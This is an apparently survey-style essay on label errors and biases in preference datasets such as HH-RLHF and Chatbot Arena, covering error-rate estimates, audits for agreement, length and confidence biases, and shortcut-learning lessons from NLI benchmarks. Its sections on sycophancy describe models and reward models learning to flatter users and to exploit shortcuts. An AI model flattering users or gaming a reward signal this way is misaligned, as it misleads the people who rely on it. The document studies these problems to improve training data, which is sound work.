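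Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, combined models with human judges. They scored every pair in HH-RLHF with eight reward models from near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark, and counted how many agreed with the recorded label. No models agreed with the label in 7.1% of pairs, one to three agreed in 18.7%, four to seven in 37.2%, and all eight in 37.1%. Most models disagreed with the label in 39% of the harmlessness pairs and 21% of the helpfulness pairs.

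They then drew 40 pairs from each of these four groups and had three annotators read all 160. The annotators could choose "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained each verdict. They endorsed the original label more often when more models agreed, so the models' votes carry information about quality. Many harmlessness pairs had two bad answers, which helps explain why the models disagreed on them.

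Yeh and colleagues examined the labels that all eight models and most of the annotators opposed, and attributed 64% of them to mislabelling. In one case, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the labeller preferred a suggestion to ask the dog over a suggestion of a dog bed and toys. In the remaining cases, both answers were harmful (9%), both were wrong or irrelevant (9%), or the disagreement came from differences over taste, criteria or how severely to judge a fault (6% each). Where the three annotators disagreed among themselves, Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of cases to mislabelling and 94% to the same three differences.

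The 64% applies only to a subset of the 7.1%, not to the whole dataset. Even if the annotators had opposed every label in the 7.1% group, its plain mistakes would make up about 4.6% of all labels. The other groups also contain mistakes, and 40 pairs per group are too few to measure any of these rates closely.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected new labels for 720 pairs from the same dataset. Their 33 annotators were graduate students on a computer science course who had an hour of training. Two students judged each pair. They gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs and picked opposite answers on 19%. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40. One verdict in five was "no clear preference". If every pair had a better answer, at least one student was wrong on each of the 19%, so the students'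 average error rate was at least 9.5%.

The students' verdicts also depended on the form of the question. When they rated the answers one at a time, their ratings implied the same verdict as their direct comparison only 60% of the time. Second opinions from judges like these can show that many pairs have no verdict that informed people would agree on, at least when the instructions deliberately leave "quality" undefined, as these did, but they cannot establish that a particular label is wrong.

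### Why model-based estimates differ

Models can check a whole dataset, which human experts cannot, so several groups have used them to estimate how many labels are wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty et al., 2025) trained a reward model on the original HH-RLHF labels, flipped the 25% that contradicted its scores, and used the flipped labels as ground truth in all its experiments. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) used Cleanlab, a software library that looks for labels that contradict a model's confident predictions, and it flagged 39%. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson et al., 2026) had a large language model check randomly chosen labels, each alongside a similar pair, and it judged 14.9% of them wrong.

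| Source | Share of HH-RLHF labels disputed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 7.1% | All of eight outside reward models |
| Song and colleagues | 14.9% | A language model, told to ignore toss-ups |
| Xu and colleagues | 25% | One reward model trained on the same labels |
| Yeh and colleagues | 25.8% | At least five of eight outside reward models |
| Pan and colleagues | 39% | Cleanlab, apparently run on single answers |

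The figure of 25% measures how badly a reward model fits its own training data. Suppose 70 labellers in 100 prefer one answer and 30 prefer the other, with no mistake on either side. A perfect reward model gives the first answer the higher score and so contradicts 30% of the labels. A model that had memorized those same labels would contradict none of them. Xu and colleagues offer evidence that flipping helped, using another language model as the judge. A policy trained on the flipped labels beat a baseline in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for the original labels, and on a set of Reddit summaries the win rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%. These results suggest that the flips did more good than harm by that judge's standards, but they don't show that a quarter of the labels were wrong.

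The 39% probably reflects a change in what the label means. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have treated each answer as a separate item, good if a labeller chose it and bad if not. But the labeller only judged which of the two answers was better. In one pair that Yeh and colleagues reproduce, a user asks which breed of dog is the smallest. In one answer the assistant says it doesn't know, and in the other it asks whether the user has a particular dog in mind. Whichever answer the labeller picks counts as good, and a detector that has seen real answers to such questions may flag it, even though the labeller made a defensible choice between two poor answers.

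Their figures for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 48% of SHP, a collection of preferences between Reddit replies, which like HH-RLHF records choices between answers. In three datasets that give each answer its own score, it flagged between 1.4% and 6.1%. The 6.1% is for UltraFeedback, where a language model assigned the scores, and it is no more reliable than the 39%. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked UltraFeedback and three other datasets with a reward model, whose rankings matched the recorded order in only 70–80% of pairs. The other 20–30% are in dispute, several times Cleanlab's figure for UltraFeedback.

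Even a stricter method gives a wide range of error estimates. Song and colleagues passed 450 suspicious pairs from the HH-RLHF test set to a language model, which confirmed 191 errors. When they added two models from other companies, at least two of the three confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in their confidence thresholds for calling a label wrong. All three may also share a bias, which would make their agreement weaker evidence, as it would for experts.

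None of the figures in the table comes from the full re-annotation procedure, in which specialists check a random sample against sources. The largest human re-reading described here used students, and Yeh and colleagues deliberately gave their three annotators no strict definition of a better answer. Specialists are most needed in medicine and law, because untrained readers can rarely tell a correct dosage or a valid precedent from a plausible but wrong one. In programming, judges can run both answers on the same tests, which catches many errors without relying on the judges' opinions. Djuhera and colleagues found fewer disputed pairs in a code-only dataset, which may be because faults such as missing features are clear. Running the code doesn't show which of two working programs is easier to maintain, so experienced programmers still need to check a sample of code labels.

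### Labels that contradict their neighbours

Many noise detectors assume that similar pairs should have similar labels. Song and colleagues use this idea in an unusually thorough way. For each pair in HH-RLHF they find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They ask a language model which of the two answers is better and record the probability it gives to the labeller's choice. Then they ask again, each time with one neighbour and its label included as an example, and measure

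shift = log P(recorded choice, with the neighbour as an example) − log P(recorded choice, with no example)

A strongly negative shift means the neighbour's label contradicts the pair's label. The method averages the shifts over the 15 neighbours, standardizes the result against the neighbours' own averages, and selects the most extreme 5.3% of pairs in either direction. Another language model then compares each selected pair with the neighbour that contradicts it most.

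This second model found the label wrong in 32.4% of the flagged pairs, compared with 14.9% of random pairs. In one flagged pair, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home, and the labeller preferred an answer that suggests a trial drive over one that recommends the bus. The neighbouring pair contains a request for help in cheating on a drink-driving charge, and there the labeller had rightly preferred a refusal. Many such errors are hard to notice when a pair is viewed alone. Filters that consider one pair at a time missed over 99% of the errors that were visible only by comparison with neighbouring pairs.

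The method also worked on HelpSteer2, where people score single answers from 0 to 4. It selected 70 pairs of similar answers in which one had the top score and the other a very low one. The judging model confirmed 18 as real contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 in a control group. In one confirmed contradiction, an answer about road-reporting systems got a 4 despite listing sources that Song and colleagues could not verify, while another answer on the subject, with equally unverifiable statistics, got a 1.

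The method misses most errors, however. In the flagged pairs, the judging model judged 2,750 labels wrong. If 14.9% of all 160,800 labels are wrong by the same standard, the total is about 24,000, so the search found just over a tenth of them. Even among the labels that fit their neighbours best, the model judged 11.2% wrong.

An error that the neighbours share is especially hard to find this way. Suppose a simple detector flags a label when most of its 15 neighbours disagree with it. In pairs like the shed, 60% of the labels favour the agreeing answer. If the neighbours are independent draws from those labels, most of the 15 will favour agreement 79% of the time, so the detector will tend to pass the wrong labels and flag the right ones. If developers flipped every flagged label, the share favouring agreement would rise from 60% to about 79%, and the best-fitting score gap in favour of agreement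 would grow from 0.41 points to 1.3.

Song and colleagues' detector is more refined because it also draws on the language model's existing knowledge. If that knowledge includes the fact that lightning can strike twice, the model should give the agreeing choice a low probability before it is shown any neighbours, and the neighbours' labels should then raise that probability sharply. But the method compares each pair's average shift with those of its neighbours, so when the whole neighbourhood shares the error, all the shifts are large and no single pair stands out.

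Reward models trained on the disputed labels have the same weakness. If most labels favour agreement, Xu and colleagues' procedure learns to score agreement higher and then flips the minority of labels that favoured correction. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method for filtering out noisy labels assumes correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, and that this assumption may fail if an adversary makes errors look systematic. Labellers who share a habit produce the same pattern without an adversary.

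After Song and colleagues trained a model on the whole dataset, it ranked the two answers as the label did in only 41% of the confirmed errors, compared with 71% of clean pairs. But a correct label surrounded by wrong ones would be hard to learn in much the same way, so difficulty in training doesn't prove that a flagged label was wrong.

### Random flips and errors with a direction

Tests that flip labels at random can make even a high error rate look harmless. Shen and colleagues saw little effect on accuracy until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. Flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels even reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, because the noise made an overconfident model less confident.

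Pan and colleagues report more damage from smaller amounts of noise, but they use a different measure. They compare predicted scores with clean labels, so a score that drifts towards the middle counts as an error even if the better answer still scores higher. With their noise-resistant method, the reward model explained 38% of the variation in HelpSteer's labels when 5% of labels were flipped, and 31% when 20% were flipped.

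Correcting scattered errors improves accuracy only slightly. When Song and colleagues corrected the errors they had confirmed in HH-RLHF and trained a new model, its accuracy on the full test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%.

Label errors can do much more harm when they mostly favour one kind of answer than when the same number are random. About 11% of the labels on the 400 re-annotated pairs were wrong. If careful judges prefer a certain short answer to a longer one by 55 to 45, flipping 11% of the labels at random leaves the short answer ahead by 54 to 46. Flipping 19% of the labels that favour the short answer and 4% of those that favour the long one, as in the example, puts the long answer ahead by 54 to 46. A robustness test should therefore include both random flips and flips in the direction that the re-annotation found, at the same overall rate.

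## Checking whether the labels favour length, agreement or confidence

Re-annotation can show which kinds of answer the label errors favour, but only on the few hundred pairs that experts have time to read. Two simpler calculations use the existing labels and can cover the whole dataset. A grader, usually a language model, compares the two answers in each pair on some feature, such as how far they agree with the user. The calculations then show whether labellers tended to pick the answer with more of that feature, but not whether they were right to do so.

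### Two ways to measure a lean

The win-loss margin is a simple count:

margin = share of pairs where the preferred answer has more of the feature − share where it has less

Suppose the preferred answer agrees more with the user in 30 pairs out of 100, less in 20, and equally in the other 50. The margin is +10%. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41 points, as in the shed example. Both the margin and the win rate are needed, because a small margin can mean that labellers only weakly favour agreement, or that they strongly favour it but few pairs differ in agreement.

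A margin gives a feature credit for everything that tends to come with it. If longer answers are also better informed, a margin for length includes all the choices that labellers made for the information. Regression divides the credit among several features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 for a tie. The fitted α is the reward for having more of the feature when the answers are equal on every other feature in the list. An α of 0.24 means that an answer with more of the feature beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time.

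### Favouring agreement is often correct

Imagine two datasets of 1,000 pairs each. In every pair, one answer agrees with the user and the other contradicts them.

| Labellers | User is right | User is wrong | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 600 pairs, agreement wins all | 400 pairs, agreement wins none | +20% |
| Sometimes flattering | 400 pairs, agreement wins all | 600 pairs, agreement wins 200 | +20% |

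The overall margins are identical, although the flattering labellers got a third of the false claims wrong. On the false claims alone, the margin is −100% for the careful labellers and −33% for the flattering ones. Good labels should produce a clearly negative margin on false claims, so a margin near zero there is already a warning.

Regression has the same weakness, even when truthfulness is one of its features. Suppose users are right in 80% of pairs, and labellers always choose the truer answer, whether or not it agrees with the user. The truthfulness feature comes from a grader that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the user's. The regression then gives agreement and truthfulness the same coefficient, 1.39, because the user's view and the grader's verdict are equally good evidence of which answer is truer. More data will not change this. A better regression includes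 an extra term for agreement with a false claim, so that the estimated preference for agreement can differ when the user is wrong.

### The regression on HH-RLHF

The usual source for the claim that preference data favour agreement is a regression in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Researchers at Anthropic took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers on about two dozen features. Two of these features measured agreement, one with the preferences, biases and beliefs that the user states and the other with those the user implies. GPT-4 also judged which answer was more truthful, more empathetic, more authoritative, or more concise and focused.

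With these features alone, the regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out set. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so these features seem to capture much of what such a model could learn. No feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user remained among the strongest features when the researchers left out any sixth of the data or removed any other feature. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

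GPT-4 did not record whether the user was right, so the coefficient for agreement averages over true and false claims. The researchers checked some of GPT-4's feature labels by hand, got similar results with another model as the grader, and argued that the remaining errors matter little in such a large dataset. But even in a large dataset, errors in judging truth can make the regression attribute some of the effect of truthfulness to agreement. The regression shows that agreement predicted what labellers chose, but not how often they chose an agreeing response when they should have preferred a correction.

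### Margins sorted by whether the user was right

The Meta paper *From Preference Data to Personalization* adds the missing information with a grader that first labels each claim the user makes. A claim may be valid, invalid, contested among experts, or unverifiable because it concerns the user's private experience, among other options. The grader then places each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

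They applied it to about 42,000 interactions from three datasets that differ in who chose the answers and how. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote on answers to their own questions, and the answers usually come from two different models. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, and annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

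| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Tie | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Overall margin** | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Margin, valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
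| Margin, contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

Much of the lean in HH-RLHF comes from valid claims, which supports the Meta team's view that annotators don't prefer flattery in general. Chatbot Arena fits this view less well because its margin for invalid moral claims is larger than its margins for valid ones. The moral category includes one-sided accounts of a quarrel and plans for revenge. In one of the team's examples, a tenant wants to use several accounts to ruin the ratings of a landlord who ignored black mould. A flattering answer sympathizes and suggests where to post the reviews, while a better one distinguishes an honest warning from fake reviews.

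The +23.4% margin may be imprecise, because the team reports any slice with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the 95% interval would be about 13 points either way. The margin would still be well above zero, but not clearly above the +14.2% for valid factual claims.

The grader also flags answers that fail to challenge a claim when they should. In most pairs, both answers have this flag or neither does. The remaining pairs are the most direct test of whether labellers reward sycophancy.

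| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer has the flag | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the rejected answer has the flag | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Share of these pairs won by the flagged answer | 58% | 55% | 50% |

The resulting margins are tiny, from +0.1 to +2.3 points, mainly because few pairs differ on the flag. In the pairs that do differ, the flagged answer wins at least half the time, though it should lose almost every time if the two answers are otherwise equally good. The Meta team takes the small margins as further evidence that the signal is weak, but this win rate makes them look less reassuring.

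The flagged answer may also win because it is better in some other way, since these counts do not adjust for other differences between the answers. Grading errors also affect the counts, because flags placed at random would produce a 50% share however good the labels were. When the team compared three graders on the same answers, kappa for the flag was only between 0.39 and 0.52. All three graders found a positive overall margin in every dataset, but the team did not repeat this check for the individual slices.

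The preferred answer was also less likely than the rejected one to wrongly dispute a valid claim, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment. Some of the preference for agreeable answers is therefore a reasonable dislike of needless contradiction.

### Comfort and tact in personal advice

Many requests contain no claim that a grader could check. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends sycophancy to such cases, defining it as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in company. An answer can protect face by offering comfort without criticism, hedging, suggesting only ways to cope when the situation calls for action, or accepting a doubtful premise.

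Researchers collected 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets and had GPT-4o check the preferred and rejected answers for emotional validation, indirect language, coping advice and acceptance of the user's framing. Only the first two were significantly more common in preferred answers. In one example, a user who hates winter asks how to get through it. The preferred and rejected answers give similar tips, but only the preferred one begins by acknowledging the feeling.

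The labels thus favoured a gentle manner but showed no sign of favouring weaker advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a gentle manner may be just what a person asking for support wants. For two of the datasets, they compared only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request, which probably shows larger differences than typical pairs would. A language model scored the answers to the 99 requests from UltraFeedback, so those scores don't measure human preferences.

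The result for framing is harder to interpret. On a separate set of advice questions, models accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for people. The preference labels favour neither accepting nor challenging the framing, so they do not explain the gap. But if nearly all the answers in the preference data accepted the framing, labellers had few chances to reward an answer that challenged it. The later version of the work, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), again reports that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. The Meta team describes the differences it found across four datasets as small.

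### Length and expressed certainty

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made similar counts for features of style, using 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference datasets that developers have used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer contained a list or similar structure, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, a reward gap of 0.64 points. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, a gap of 0.18. Labellers may have chosen answers with lists because those answers were easier to use, and the raw counts cannot separate that reason from a liking for the format.

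Bharadwaj and colleagues measured length in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and correlated the difference between the two answers with the label. The correlation was about the same as in a separate experiment where people compared answers that differed mainly in length. Across all five features in that experiment, the correlations with human choices were mild and slightly negative on average, so there is little sign of a strong preference for padding. But Skywork may be an unusually favourable case, because one of its parts, OffsetBias, was designed to counter such biases. The Anthropic regression is inconclusive too, because its question about conciseness also asks whether the answer stays on topic.

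Measuring length directly requires adapting both methods. One answer is almost always longer, so ties nearly disappear, and a margin counts a difference of five words the same as one of 500. A regression can avoid this by using the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. The slices also have to reflect whether the extra text was useful, for instance by separating requests that need one line from those that need a full explanation. A preference for the longer answer is much more suspicious when the question is "What is the capital of Chile?" than when the request is to explain a tax form.

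The Anthropic regression includes expressed certainty as its "authoritative" feature, which covers confident, commanding or forceful writing that may lack nuance. In some versions of the analysis, this feature predicted the labels better than agreement did. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that people gave assertive answers higher quality scores. The preference seems to reverse for personal advice, where Cheng and colleagues found more hedging in the preferred answers. Their measure of hedging also covers polite suggestions, so it may reflect tact more than doubt. Still, a single coefficient for confidence could hide a preference for firm answers about facts and gentle ones about relationships.

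The check for confidence needs to separate pairs where the more confident answer is correct from pairs where it is wrong. If the more confident answer is correct in 70% of pairs, perfect labellers will choose it 70% of the time. A preference for the confident answer in pairs where it is wrong is a warning sign that the labels favour confidence.

### Do the labels teach flattery?

One interpretation is that people like to be told they are right, and a model trained on their choices learns to tell them so. The regression supports this, as does the finding that Chatbot Arena voters reward agreement with invalid moral claims. The other interpretation is that the labels favour agreement slightly, to a degree that depends on who is choosing and what they have been asked to do.

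The details favour the local reading. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own claims, whereas in HH-RLHF crowdworkers played the user. This may explain why the margin for the more agreeable answer on invalid moral claims is so much higher in Chatbot Arena than the +3.4% in HH-RLHF. The margin also varies with the user's attitude. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, it is +21.8% when the user seems defensive or wants validation and +13.4% when the user invites criticism. For invalid claims from users who invite criticism, it is −3.5%, meaning these voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

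Even labellers from one country, working under the same instructions, do not always prefer the same kind of answer. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, the margin was +10.1% for invalid factual claims and −14.2% for contested claims that users made about themselves. Each figure comes from only about 100 choices, because the team turned every four-way choice into three pairs, so the exact sizes are unreliable. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. No experiment has changed the instructions while keeping the pairs fixed.

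Some sycophancy does not come from preference labels. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, before and after successive stages of training. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every later version, including those trained only to imitate example answers, with no preference training. A developer who removed every label that favours flattery might therefore still get a model that gives in too easily when users object.

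A "local" bias can still be harmful. The Meta team trained no models on the labels it audited, so its margins show what the labels favour but not how far training would amplify it. The team also points out that if most users' claims are valid, a reward model can learn agreement as a shortcut even from correct labels. It may then score agreement highly in the shed example too, even if every labeller who saw a false claim chose the correction.

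## Learning from language benchmarks that could be solved by shortcuts

Accuracy on held-out pairs will not reveal that a reward model has learned a shortcut. Language understanding researchers had the same problem in 2018 and 2019, when they found that models with high benchmark scores had often learned something much simpler than the intended task. They devised tests that developers can adapt to preference data.

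### Guessing the label from half of the input

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction), or neither (neutral). Suppose the premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment. A hypothesis that she sells the sticks to provide for her family is neutral, and one that she takes no money for them is a contradiction. The example comes from SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs. Crowdworkers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

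The label depends on the premise, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to guess it reliably. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the same baseline.

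The classifier had picked up annotation artifacts, patterns that come from how the crowdworkers wrote. A quick way to contradict a caption is to add a negation or say that the people in it are asleep, so "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" were signs of contradiction. "Cat" was another, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, often because workers had added a reason or a purpose. The instructions may have contributed too. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment said that there were animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" were two of the strongest signs of entailment.

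Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading NLI models, which read both sentences. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the examples that the premise-blind classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The models had therefore learned more than the artifacts, but less than their overall scores suggested. The second group probably also contains more mislabelled and unusual examples, which may explain part of the drop.

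Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets and beat the commonest-label guess on six, with 69.0% on SNLI. To find giveaway words, they calculated

P(label | word) = hypotheses with the word and the label / hypotheses with the word

"Nobody" occurred 52 times in their count, always in a contradiction, and 91% of the hypotheses with "asleep" were contradictions.

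One of their results shows that a model can score well on partial input without exploiting an artifact. In a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. It correctly accepted that some experts were sentient and rejected that a campaign was, which anyone who knows what the words mean can do without a premise.

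### An argument test that BERT passed without the argument

In the argument reasoning comprehension task, a model reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two statements makes the reason support the claim. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, concluded that nobody could solve the task by looking at words or phrases alone.

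BERT, a leading language model of the time, reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) retrained it on only the two candidate statements, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still reached 71%. The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64% of the questions, only one candidate contained it, and that candidate was right 61% of the time.

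Niven and Kao removed these cues by mirroring the data. Negating the claim makes the other candidate correct, so they included each question in both forms. Every word in the candidates then appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. When BERT was trained only on the original questions, its accuracy on the mirrored data was 53% at best and 50% on average. When they also trained models on mirrored questions, accuracy rose above chance again. They attribute this to patterns linking words in the claims to words in the candidates.

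### Why the usual test missed the problem

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases like these from across machine learning and defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under other conditions. In one case, a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse at new hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token in the image, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

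Researchers usually split one dataset at random into a training set and a test set, so any artifact ends up in both. If a shortcut gives the right label in a share s of the examples, then

test accuracy = s × (accuracy where the shortcut works) + (1 − s) × (accuracy where it misleads)

Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of examples (s = 0.9). A model that only follows the shortcut gets all of those right and all the others wrong, so it scores 90%. A model that understands the task but gets 10% of the examples in each group wrong also scores 90%. The two scores stay equal however large the test set is, and a larger training set drawn in the same way has the same artifact.

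McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, therefore built a challenge set, HANS, which scores the two groups separately. They suspected that NLI models relied on three rules:

| Rule | Example where it fails |
|---|---|
| If the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, it entails the hypothesis | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
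| A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| A premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

MultiNLI's training data did little to keep models from learning the first rule, since 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. A model could fit 133 of those 261 by adding a second shortcut about negation.

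HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs. The rules give the right answer for the half with entailment and the wrong answer for the half without it. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including a version of BERT that scored 84% on the ordinary test. All four were nearly perfect on the first half and mostly scored below 10% on the second. A model that guessed at random would score about 50% on both halves, so a score near zero on the second is strong evidence that a model follows a rule. The second half was not unusually hard for people. Crowdworkers scored 77% on it and 75% on the first.

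### Partial-input baselines for preference data

For preference data, a partial-input baseline tries to predict which answer the labeller chose, using information that should not be enough to do so. The simplest baseline uses only the difference in length between the two answers. Another trains the reward model as usual but without the prompt. If the order of the answers is random, guessing is right 50% of the time, and any accuracy above that shows how well a reward model could predict the labeller's choices from that information alone.

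Length does not always predict the label. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and length alone barely separated them. But a reward model may rely on length more than its labels justify, so its scores should be checked separately. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward scores correlated strongly with length in models trained on three other datasets.

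*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit of this kind. It examines EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which a person watches a video clip and picks the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it, each written by a different AI model. Yang and colleagues fitted a simple regression that used only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. They also picked out the 34% of pairs in which the person preferred the description from the model with the worse overall record. The scores below are weighted F1, a measure close to accuracy.

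| Predictor | All pairs | Pairs won by the model with the worse record |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| Length and name of the writing model | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge, text only | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge, text, 12 video frames and audio | 66.8 | 27.5 |
| Untrained judge with video | 64.3 | 36.5 |

The judges did not see the models' names, but a simple classifier could tell from a description's style which model wrote it 99.5% of the time. Watching the video made almost no difference to the overall score. A judge could therefore reach the usual score on this benchmark by recognizing which model wrote each description.

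These results have two other possible explanations. The first is noise, because only one person labelled each pair, and careless labels may keep every predictor from scoring above about 66. Similarly, *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that a strong model did hardly better with the premise than without it on the later rounds of a deliberately difficult benchmark, because both versions did badly. The second is that some of the writing models may be better at describing emotions, in which case favouring them is reasonable. The untrained judge favoured the same models even though it had never seen the labels.

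Noise also distorts the last column. Suppose the model with the better record deserves to win 75% of pairs, and 15% of the labels are wrong at random. The label then goes against the record in 32.5% of pairs, and only 65% of those labels are right, so a perfect judge would score about 65% on those pairs. Noise of this size can't explain the trained judges' scores of 20 to 42, which are far lower. But developers should not select challenge pairs by looking for labels that contradict the shortcut, because this also selects for wrong labels.

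*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's stated needs with one that ignores them. Classifiers that saw only features of style, such as the frequencies of words like "the" and "of", picked out the right kind of answer 61–65% of the time. Many of the reward models tested scored in the same range, and the best reached only 76%, so the classifier result is weak support for the paper's conclusion that style is not a usable shortcut. Better evidence is that rewriting every answer in different words changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points. But such rewriting may leave length and organization much as they were, so it doesn't rule out those cues.

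Developers can also remove part of the input to a finished reward model to test whether the model relies on it. Retraining on partial input instead tests whether the data can be solved without the missing part. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input of reward models that score solutions to maths problems. When one of these models chose the best of 16 solutions without the question, average accuracy across four benchmarks fell only from 66.5% to 66.1%. Replacing the question with a different one, or changing its numbers, changed the scores more than removing it, so the model did use the question when there was one. A worked solution often repeats the important parts of the problem, which may explain why removing the question lowered accuracy so little.

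*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on only the first 40–50% of each answer and found little loss in accuracy. The opening of an answer may indicate the quality of the rest, but this result means a reward model can reach nearly the same accuracy without learning to detect errors in the second half.

None of these baselines works well for sycophancy. Removing the prompt hides what the user believes, so a prompt-blind model can't detect whether an answer agrees with the user, except from phrases such as "you're right". The appropriate baseline is a model that is given information about which answer agrees more with the user, but not about whether the user is right. If it predicts the labels almost as well as the full reward model, the data do little to train the reward model to check the user's claim.

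Developers should run the baselines on each kind of prompt as well as on the whole dataset. A shortcut confined to one kind, such as the 5,000 false-belief pairs among the 100,000 pairs in the earlier case, would hardly change the overall score, so the data can contain a shortcut even if a baseline scores 50% overall.

### Challenge sets and rebalancing

A challenge set in the style of HANS would contain pairs where the user is wrong and the correction is better, where the shorter answer is better, or where the hesitant answer is right and the confident one wrong. It also needs pairs where the better answer is the one that agrees with the user, is longer, or sounds more confident. Otherwise a reward model that always favors responses contradicting the user would get a perfect score on the pairs that test agreement. Developers should report accuracy on the two groups separately and treat a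 score well below 50% on the first as a sign that the model follows the shortcut.

Preference labels need more care than NLI labels did. In NLI, some kinds of example were too common, but Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts don't make any individual example wrong. Preference data can also contain wrong labels. A challenge set that keeps them may give a sycophantic reward model a passing score, so experts have to relabel the challenge pairs.

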